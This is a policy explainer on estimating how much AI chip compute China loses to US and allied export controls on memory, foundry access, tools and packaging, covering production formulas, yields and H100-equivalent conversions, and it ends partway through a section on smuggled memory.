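# How much AI compute China loses to controls on memory, foundry access, chipmaking tools and packaging

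## Which controls are at issue, and what is forgone compute?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Chinese companies design such chips and make some of them in China, but firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States run most of the best factories and make most of the best memory and machinery. Since 2019 the United States and several allies have restricted four of these inputs: high-bandwidth memory, manufacture at the Taiwanese company TSMC, advanced chipmaking tools, and some of the equipment for advanced packaging. Analysts disagree about how much computing power China has lost and which restriction accounts for most of the loss. To follow their estimates, a reader needs to know how a chip is made, when each restriction took effect, and what a "loss" measures.

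### The parts of an AI chip and the firms that make them

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon (a die) or the complete packaged device. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, describes the packaged device as having two core components, logic and memory. The logic die does the arithmetic, while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data and moves it in and out of that die.

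A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds logic dies on a thin disk of silicon called a wafer. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS, an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, which add and remove material until the circuits are complete. The foundry then cuts the wafer into dies. A single logic die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's most capable AI chip in 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC, the leading foundry, makes Nvidia's processors. Its main Chinese counterpart is SMIC, whose best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures. The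 TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

Much of that difference comes from lithography, the step in which a machine prints the circuit pattern with light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it sells them for up to nearly $400 million each. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). SMIC has DUV machines but no EUV ones, so it prints finer patterns by multipatterning, which splits one intricate pattern into several simpler exposures. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that TSMC made its early 7-nanometre chips this way. The extra steps lower a factory's throughput and raise its costs.

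Memory is made separately. A memory company makes dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM), stacks them and connects them through tiny vertical holes in the silicon (through-silicon vias). The result is an HBM stack, and a 910C needs eight. The stacks matter because a processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half of the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. In 2023 SK Hynix of South Korea had 53 percent of the HBM market, Samsung 38 percent and Micron of the United States 9 percent. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce HBM in volume.

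The two routes meet in advanced packaging. A packaging plant sets the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, so that they work as one chip. TSMC does this itself for many of its customers. In China, the largest packaging companies are JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics. A bad package can waste every good die and stack inside it. After testing, the finished chip goes to the company that designed it. Huawei is the largest Chinese designer, and Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete with it for domestic memory.

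A factory needs both logic dies and memory to finish an AI chip, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Much of the argument over which control matters most depends on this fact.

### The controls, stage by stage

Most of the restrictions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Exporters usually need a licence, and the bureau's policy is to refuse most applications. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all depend on American tools, so the rule covers their most advanced products.

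The earliest control is Dutch and dates from 2019, when the first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to stop sales of EUV machines to China. ASML's export licence ran out at the end of that June and no new one followed, according to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. ASML maintains that it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. American officials suggested in 2026 that one might be operating there, but DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reports that nobody had made any evidence public.

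Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to serve it, but Huawei went on designing its own processors and having foreign foundries make them. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* then announced that foundries using American equipment would need a licence to make Huawei's designs, with 120 days' grace for work already in production. Caixin Global's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions* (2020) reported that TSMC's chairman told investors the company had accepted no new Huawei orders after 15 May 2020. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* dates the end of shipments to 15 September.

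That rule targeted one company and its affiliates, which left room for intermediaries. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). The foundry due-diligence rule took effect on 16 January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). It requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence to export certain advanced chips unless a trusted designer attests that the chip falls below the performance limit, or an acceptable packager verifies its transistor count (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). A further rule in November 2026 narrowed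 the ways that designers without approved status can meet these conditions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security widened its controls on tools. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), listed new restrictions on equipment, and on almost any supplies for Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below or DRAM at 18 nanometres and below. The same package restricted sales of finished AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Netherlands began to require licences for the more capable DUV machines in September 2023. A year later, it took over the licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, from the United States. ASML's *Statement regarding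 Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a technical change.

HBM was the last of these to be controlled. Chinese firms could buy it in very large volumes until December 2024, and they built up a stockpile. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), gave exporters until the end of that month to comply. According to CSIS, the ban covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which includes HBM2E and every later generation. Suppliers may still sell HBM2, which dates from 2016 and is below the threshold, to Chinese buyers who will not put it into AI chips.

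| In force | Stage | Control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | Tools | Netherlands stops licensing EUV sales to China | eeNews Europe; IAPS |
| May 2020; TSMC shipments end 15 September 2020 | Foundry | Foundries using US tools need a licence to make Huawei's designs | US Department of Commerce; TSMC |
| 7 to 21 October 2022, in phases | Tools; finished chips | US limits on chipmaking equipment and on advanced AI chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
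| September 2023 | Tools | Dutch licences for the more capable DUV machines | DutchNews |
| 2 December 2024; HBM compliance by 31 December | Memory; tools | Country-wide ban on advanced HBM, with new limits on tools | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 16 January 2025 | Foundry; packaging | Due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Foundry; packaging | Fewer ways to satisfy the due-diligence rule | Morrison Foerster |

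The stages overlap. Tool controls affect memory and packaging as well as logic, because CXMT needs advanced equipment to make DRAM and still more to turn DRAM into HBM. The December 2024 package restricted sales of HBM, machines for making through-silicon vias, and equipment useful for multipatterning. Enforcement is also uneven. CXMT was still absent from the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An estimate of the compute lost to "the memory control" therefore has to specify whether it covers the ban on buying HBM, the limits on the tools for making it, or both.

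### Output, gap and loss

Forgone compute is the compute that China would have obtained without a given control, minus the compute that it did obtain:

forgone compute = compute without the control − actual compute

Nobody can observe the first term, so an analyst has to construct it by deciding which control to remove, which others to leave in place, what period to cover, and how Chinese companies would have behaved. Their behavior is hard to judge because the controls may also push China to build its own industry faster, as some critics argue. If the critics are right, part of today's domestic output exists because of the controls, and simply counting missing parts overstates the net loss. Chips bought from abroad also complicate the estimate, since they can replace compute that Chinese factories failed to produce.

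Most published figures measure China's actual output or its gap with American companies, rather than the compute it loses to the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in peak arithmetic speed to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's chips for the same year equal about 23 million H100s, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute. IAPS puts China's domestic production of AI chips in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of the amount that American companies produce, and offers the figure as evidence of how well the tool controls have worked. The controls probably explain a good part of the difference. But Nvidia's lead also reflects its designs, its software, its customers' spending and TSMC's long experience, and China would not have matched all of these by 2026 even without the controls.

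The compute a country loses to controls can be much smaller than its gap with a rival. Suppose a country finishes 40 units of AI compute in a year while its rival finishes 1,000, a gap of 960 units. The country has enough memory for 40 units and enough logic dies for 50, and foreign controls limit its supply of both. Without the memory control, output would rise only to 50, because the country would then run out of logic dies. The loss from the memory control is therefore 10 units, about a hundredth of the gap. (Those 10 units are a fifth of what the country would have made and a quarter of what it did make, so any percentage needs a stated base.) If only the control on logic dies were removed, output would stay at 40, so the loss from that control is zero. Now suppose the country could finish 300 units without either control. The loss from the two controls together is 260 units, even though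 the losses measured separately are 10 and zero.

Real estimates can mislead in the opposite direction, because a large increase in Chinese output may barely narrow the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers what would happen if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its domestic suppliers could provide. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to roughly 11 million, but it would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. That elevenfold increase would matter to Chinese AI companies short of chips, even though Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia. The scenario tests an extreme case that Epoch AI itself considers implausible, and it does not estimate how much HBM Huawei would have bought in an open market.

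A control can reduce the number of chips, the quality of each chip, or both. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each delivers roughly a seventh of the compute on paper, for a combined gap of about 25 times. Limits on chipmaking tools plausibly reduce both number and quality. Without EUV, SMIC fits fewer transistors into each die, and a difficult process also lowers the yield (the share of dies that work). Yield falls most for large dies, because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950.

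Huawei has found a way to make more chips despite a memory shortage, but at lower quality. About half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are a version called the 950PR, which probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory in place of HBM. It moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which has the same compute die and uses HBM. The two versions are equal in a count of chips or a measure of peak arithmetic speed. The 950PR suits the stage when a model reads the user's input, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. For work that depends on fast memory, neither figure will include all of China's loss from the HBM control.

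## How do analysts estimate China's chip output and convert it to compute?

Huawei does not disclose how many Ascend chips it makes, so analysts estimate the number from its supply of parts. They start with the number of working logic dies and HBM stacks they think the company can obtain, work out how many complete sets these would make, and subtract the packages that fail. They then convert the chips to a common unit of compute, which gives an estimate of actual output. To estimate the compute lost to a control, they must repeat the calculation as if the control did not exist, so any weakness in the method affects both estimates.

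### The production formula

The calculation comes down to one line:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Whichever quotient is smaller marks the binding stage, the input in shortest supply relative to need. Packaging yield applies in either case, since a failed package usually wastes both. The supply of good dies is itself a product of several estimates:

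good logic dies = wafer starts × share of wafers for AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield

Epoch AI uses the same arithmetic to estimate how much foreign HBM Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Chinese firms had accumulated about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older chip with four stacks, and 610,000 910Cs, which have eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, but at a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 more 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work.

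Ignoring packaging losses can substantially overstate chip output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 13 million memory stacks with 1.6 million 910Cs, which is eight stacks per chip with no allowance for packaging losses. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, the same stacks would give 1.3 million working chips, and with 70 percent about 1.1 million.

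The formula also has to match the chip's design. The 910C has two dies and eight HBM stacks, but the 950DT has four stacks of at least 24 gigabytes each, and the 950PR probably has none. A forecast that divides all of China's HBM by eight will leave out any Ascends that use slower memory, and it will get the number of 950DTs wrong unless it also adjusts for the size of the stacks. Epoch AI avoids this problem by assigning each source of memory to the chip it fits and adding up the results.

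### Where the inputs come from

Factory capacity figures come mostly from research firms and the trade press. Patel and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce, a market research firm, has reported 50,000 a month.

The share of those wafers that goes to AI chips is harder to estimate because Huawei and SMIC can change it. In 2025 the share was fairly low. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, which are smaller, yield better and made more business sense, according to Patel and colleagues. They think the split between phone and AI chips could change quickly. Other Chinese phone companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still use TSMC to make their processors, so SMIC does not need to reserve wafers for them.

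Die yield usually reaches the public through the press. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier, and was aiming for 60 percent, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). Analysts can compare such reports with a standard approximation, in which defects fall at random across the wafer:

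die yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Yield falls exponentially with die area, so large dies are much harder to produce. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70 percent of those dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The same formula would give a yield of 18 percent for a 666-square-millimetre die, about the size of those in the 910C, and 35 percent for a 400-square-millimetre die, as in the Ascend 950.

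The gap between 18 percent and the reported 40 does not prove the report wrong, because the 70 percent is Epoch AI's assumption and SMIC may have fewer defects than the example assumes. "Yield" can also mean either the share of dies that are flawless or the share that are usable. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* points out that a factory can still use a defective die by switching off its faulty cores or running it more slowly. A factory where four dies in five have defects may therefore scrap far fewer than that. An analyst who takes a figure for flawless dies as the figure for usable ones will underestimate output.

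Teardowns, in which a laboratory opens a finished chip, give firmer evidence about design. Particle's *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that the analysis company TechInsights found TSMC dies and older HBM2E memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside the 910C. A teardown can establish the number, size and maker of a chip's dies and memory stacks, but not how many such chips exist or whether later batches use the same suppliers.

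Product documents sometimes reveal details that would otherwise require a teardown. Huawei lists 96-gigabyte and 144-gigabyte versions of the 950DT, both with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Epoch AI reasons that the smaller version probably has four shorter memory stacks, which are also easier for a new memory maker to produce. Epoch rules out a normal chip with one of its four stacks disabled, because that would leave 108 gigabytes and only 3 terabytes per second.

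For companies that report their sales, analysts can divide revenue by price instead of counting parts. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, and can compare its estimates with a rare public disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang's figures, which cover chips outside China through October 2025, were 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Even with quarterly accounts and reported prices, the method was 8 percent too high for Hopper and about 15 percent too low for Blackwell.

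Nothing comparable exists for Huawei. Epoch AI bases its count of Cambricon's chips on that company's annual report, but its figure for Huawei's past sales combines other analysts' estimates. Two published totals for Huawei may therefore agree because both rely on the same research firm, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that either is right.

Analysts also check their estimates against leaked production plans. Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. According to Particle, Bloomberg reported a target of about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. The two Bloomberg figures are easy to confuse because one counts chips and the other counts dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so 600,000 of them would use 1.2 million. Both reports describe plans, which Huawei may not meet.

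### Grunewald's model for 2026

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, combined such inputs to forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026. He models logic dies and memory separately, which shows the size of the gap between the two stages.

To estimate die output, Grunewald begins with 60,000 wafer starts a month, the same figure that Patel and colleagues give for SMIC in 2026. He assigns 75 percent of them to Huawei and half of Huawei's share to AI chips, which leaves 22,500 wafers a month, or 270,000 a year. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 dies of 666 square millimetres, so those wafers would carry about 21.6 million dies before any losses. Grunewald bases his yield estimate on three reported figures of 35, 40 and 65 percent. By this rough arithmetic, those yields would give 7.6 million, 8.6 million and 14 million good dies. Grunewald's own median estimate is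 9.4 million.

Memory supply is less certain. Grunewald gives equal weight to two estimates of HBM supply. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, while Grunewald's own estimate has a median of 7 million stacks and an 80 percent interval from 2.5 million to 18.6 million. He assumes eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70 percent.

Each row of the table applies the production formula to one of these figures and shows how many chips Huawei could finish if that input were the only limit.

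| Input | Supply | Complete sets | Working chips at 70% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies, median | 9.4 million | 4.7 million | 3.3 million |
| HBM stacks, SemiAnalysis | 2 million | 250,000 | 175,000 |
| HBM stacks, Grunewald's median | 7 million | 875,000 | 610,000 |
| HBM stacks, top of Grunewald's 80% interval | 18.6 million | 2.3 million | 1.6 million |

Memory limits the number of finished chips in every case. With 7 million stacks, Huawei would need only 1.75 million good dies to use up all its memory, less than a fifth of the median supply. Memory would stop being the limit only at about 38 million stacks, twice the top of Grunewald's range. Likely errors in the die estimate, such as assuming a yield of 35 percent when the true yield is 65, therefore don't change the number of finished chips. An error in the memory estimate changes it proportionally, and the two central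 estimates of memory supply differ by a factor of three and a half.

This finding depends on the assumption that SMIC gives Huawei's AI chips a large share of its wafers. It also applies only to a single year and to chips that use HBM. The 950PR uses logic dies but no HBM, so each one Huawei makes reduces the surplus of logic dies.

Grunewald's forecast uses Monte Carlo simulation, a method of calculating with uncertain numbers. The analyst gives each input a range of plausible values and decides how likely each part of the range is. A computer picks a value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times with new values. The median is the middle result, and an 80 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the results.

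The method suits the production formula because each run applies the smaller-of-two step separately. In a run that combines very few dies with a great deal of memory, dies limit output, and the simulation counts how often this happens. An analyst can also keep two conflicting estimates instead of averaging them. With equal weights, about half of the runs use SemiAnalysis's stack count and half use a value from Grunewald's range. The results then tend to fall into a low group and a high group, which a single median can describe poorly.

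A simulation's accuracy depends on its input ranges, which analysts set by judgement, and running it more times does not correct a poor range. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used 200,000 simulation runs on a related problem, estimating how many Nvidia chips smugglers brought into China in 2025. After news of one alleged smuggling scheme, the author raised the lower end of a range, and the median estimate rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

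### Correcting for time

A capacity figure for "2026" can mean the average over the year or the rate a factory reaches in December. The two are very different for a production line that is growing sixfold in a year. In its model of Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI treats the published figures as year-end rates. It also allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the completion of the chip that uses it.

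Estimates of annual output depend heavily on how quickly production rises during the year. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would start 30,000 a month in 2026. At 30,000 a month all year, the total would be 360,000 wafers. If the monthly rate instead rises in a straight line and reaches 30,000 only in December, the average would be about 17,500 a month and the total about 210,000.

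The lag then excludes most of the months with the most wafer starts, because only wafers that CXMT starts by the end of July can end up in chips by December. On the straight-line path, those wafers total about 86,000, and wafers from the last five months of 2025 add at most 25,000. The memory in chips finished in 2026 therefore comes from roughly a quarter to a third of the wafers implied by the simple reading.

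Epoch AI reports that the two corrections together reduce its full model's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four. The median estimate is about 240,000 chips, so the same wafer figures would have implied nearly a million without the corrections. Few other choices in the model can matter as much, and a reader who sees only the headline number would not know about this one.

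Correcting for timing affects logic dies much less, because the correction is largest for the fastest-growing input, which in 2026 is HBM. If SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month is also a year-end rate, up from 45,000 a year earlier, the same correction would cut Grunewald's supply of dies by about a fifth, to around 7.5 million. That is still far more than the memory could match.

Epoch AI applies similar adjustments to American chip designers, with different delays. In its dataset on chip components, it estimates TSMC's monthly packaging capacity by interpolating linearly between year-end estimates. It assumes that a chip is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is completed and eight weeks after packaging starts. These delays are shorter than the five-month delay because the latter also includes the time needed to make the memory.

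Chips that aren't finished by the end of one year count toward the next year's output. For example, memory from wafers that CXMT starts in the autumn of 2026 should appear in chips in 2027. Changing the assumed delay can therefore substantially change annual estimates of output or forgone output, even if the total over several years stays about the same.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, analysts weight each one by its speed. A chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it works with, since shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

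Total processing performance (TPP) puts these formats on one scale. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both formats. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as a test of which chips need an export licence. Regulators also add up the scores of separate chips. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allows a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s.

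An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI normally compares speeds in an 8-bit format, but the 910C has no built-in support for that format, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed instead. TrendForce puts the 910C's 16-bit speed at 800 trillion operations a second, or 0.81 H100e. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts 650,000 910Cs as 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 each. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and counts as 0.51 H100e.

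The newer 950-type chip therefore scores lower than the older 910C, at least partly because Huawei made its dies smaller. These weights also account for Epoch AI's total for 2026. Its forecast includes 430,000 910Cs at about 0.8 H100e each and 1.07 million 950-type chips at about 0.5 H100e each, or about 880,000 H100e altogether.

Chips rank differently by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200, a later version with the same arithmetic speed and more memory. The table shows four chips' performance on each measure as a multiple of the H100's, using specifications from Epoch AI, TrendForce and SemiAnalysis.

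| Chip | Peak arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |

Which measure is better depends on the work. Training a model takes a lot of arithmetic. Inference, the running of a finished model, is often held up waiting for data, so memory bandwidth matters more. ChinaTalk illustrates this with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the chip's arithmetic is slow. But its memory is so fast that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference.

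The choice of measure more than doubles Grunewald's total. He expects the chips China acquires in 2026 to equal 320,000 Nvidia B300s, a more recent chip than the H100, when compared by arithmetic speed, and 670,000 when compared by memory bandwidth. Both figures cover everything China acquires, including the imported Nvidia H200s that make up the largest part, and neither is an estimate of the compute China loses to controls.

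Most of the difference comes from the chips' specifications. Nvidia has increased arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth from one generation to the next. A B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, and its memory moves 8 terabytes per second. An H200 has 29 percent of that TPP but 60 percent of the bandwidth, and a 910C has about 24 percent of the TPP and 40 percent of the bandwidth. A stock of older or weaker chips therefore converts to about twice as many B300s by memory bandwidth as by TPP.

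China's position relative to Nvidia also depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's output in 2026 is nearly 200 times Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM by arithmetic, and 71 times by bandwidth. Huawei is far behind on both, but the choice of measure changes an estimate of China's compute by a factor of more than two.

The number format also affects comparisons. Epoch AI rates a B300 at 6.75 times an Ascend 950 using 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's latest chips process especially fast. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, matches equivalent formats and gets a ratio of about five to one for closely related chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Most estimates of China's output still use arithmetic alone.

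### What the chips deliver in use

H100-equivalents compare chips by their specifications, but no chip reaches its peak speed on real work. How close it comes depends on the software that divides a task among thousands of chips and keeps them supplied with data. Nvidia's CUDA software is much more mature than Huawei's CANN. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same Nvidia hardware produced nearly five times as much text per second with one inference program as with another, so a difference in software can matter more than a generation of hardware.

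According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference. This is the best-known measure of the Ascend's real performance, but it applies only to inference. Since a 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed on paper, the finding would cut its H100e value by a further quarter.

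The evidence for the 60 percent number is thin. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces it to an article on a WeChat account called AGIHunt. Connatser's *Huawei adds DeepSeek optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quotes a social media post by Yuchen Jin, an AI industry figure, who attributed the number to developers' experience and added that hand-written code gave better results. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* mentions DeepSeek reports that have since been deleted. None of the three gives the model, the settings or how many chips were tested. The number is plausible, but it dates from early 2025 and is a weak basis for a precise discount.

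Later claims are more favourable to Huawei. A paper by Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow found that a CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 910Cs, outperformed Nvidia's H800 and H100 in running DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. Huawei has an obvious interest in that result. The system also relies on fast links among many chips, so its performance is weak evidence of how a single 910C would perform in an ordinary server.

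Cunningham gives the most detailed comparison by type of work. He starts from a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said 16,000 Huawei chips equal about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham then compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 used in Nvidia's rack systems. He finds that one GB300 equals about two 950DTs in memory, five in raw arithmetic, and roughly three in inference. He estimates that it equals eight to ten for training the most advanced models.

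These ratios come from an engineering model, not side-by-side tests. If they are about right, H100-equivalents undervalue Huawei's chips for inference and overvalue them for training, so a single percentage adjustment for software would be wrong for at least one of the two.

Training puts Huawei at a greater disadvantage because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. Cunningham assumes that Ascends run the model's calculations at 30 percent of their peak speed, the figure Huawei reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 chips. He also assumes that failures and restarts leave 40 to 75 percent of the scheduled time for useful work, which reduces the average to 12 to 23 percent of peak. Nvidia's chips also fall well short of their peak in training, so analysts should discount Huawei's output only by the difference between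 the two companies.

Chinese chips have a mixed record in actual training runs. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 the delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham judges this technically feasible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, but Meituan has not published the utilisation it achieved. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* reports that the team used at least 1,000 910Cs for post-training, the later and less demanding stage, on a DeepSeek model of the same size. These runs show that large-scale training is possible on domestic hardware,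 but not how efficient it is.

Analysts can also test the conversion by starting from the work that China's chips do. A companion ChinaTalk article estimates that training and serving Chinese models requires at least about 558,000 H100e. It then assumes that only 20 percent of the fleet is in use at any time, because chips are also in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. That raises the total to 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly what the first article found by counting chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. However, this agreement depends on the assumed utilisation rate. At 40 percent, the same work would imply a fleet of 1.4 million H100e, and at 10 percent, 5.6 million.

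Doubts about a chip's real performance can change the estimate of compute lost without changing the percentage lost. Suppose a control reduces Huawei's output from a million 910Cs to 600,000. The loss is 40 percent whether each chip is worth 0.8 of an H100 or 0.6, because the same discount applies to the chips Huawei made and those it did not. The absolute loss, however, is 320,000 H100e at 0.8 and 240,000 at 0.6. If the missing chips would have been Nvidia's, or if the control caused Huawei to switch to a different Ascend, an analyst has to decide how much each kind of chip is worth for a particular kind of work before calculating even the percentage.

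## How much output have the limits on high-bandwidth memory cost?

The United States banned sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, but Huawei had bought enough beforehand to keep building chips with foreign memory through 2025 and into 2026. Most of the loss therefore falls in 2026 and later. The most explicit published estimate is that Huawei will make over 4.7 million fewer chips in 2026 than it would with enough HBM. That figure assumes Huawei could have bought all the memory its factories could use, but memory makers had none left to sell that year. If Chinese companies could have bought only the same amount again as they bought before the ban, the loss would be closer to a million chips.

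### The stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly sold 11.4 million of China's 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including 7 million in the month between the ban's announcement and its compliance deadline. Samsung had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips, so it had good reason to sell to Chinese customers.

Those customers also had nine months' warning of the ban from US officials, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a policy commentary, and Huawei and Baidu had bought 6 million stacks before the final rush. The last 7 million stacks were probably worth more than $1 billion, or at least $140 each.

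The one-month grace period made a large difference. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, 7 million memory stacks are enough for 700,000 working 910Cs, compared with the 805,000 Ascends of all types that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in 2025.

Stockpiling also makes it hard to assign the loss to a particular year. Huawei bought much of the memory in its 2025 chips early because it expected a ban. As a result, the ban appears to do little in 2025 and then to take effect all at once in 2026.

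### Smuggled memory

The ban covered bare HBM stacks but not stacks already built into a chip. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used this gap in late 2024 and early 2025. They loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors that met the export limits, and buyers in China could then remove the memory. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied non-functional chips of this kind. Because the two companies' revenues had returned to normal, Patel and colleagues believed by September 2025 that the trade had stopped.

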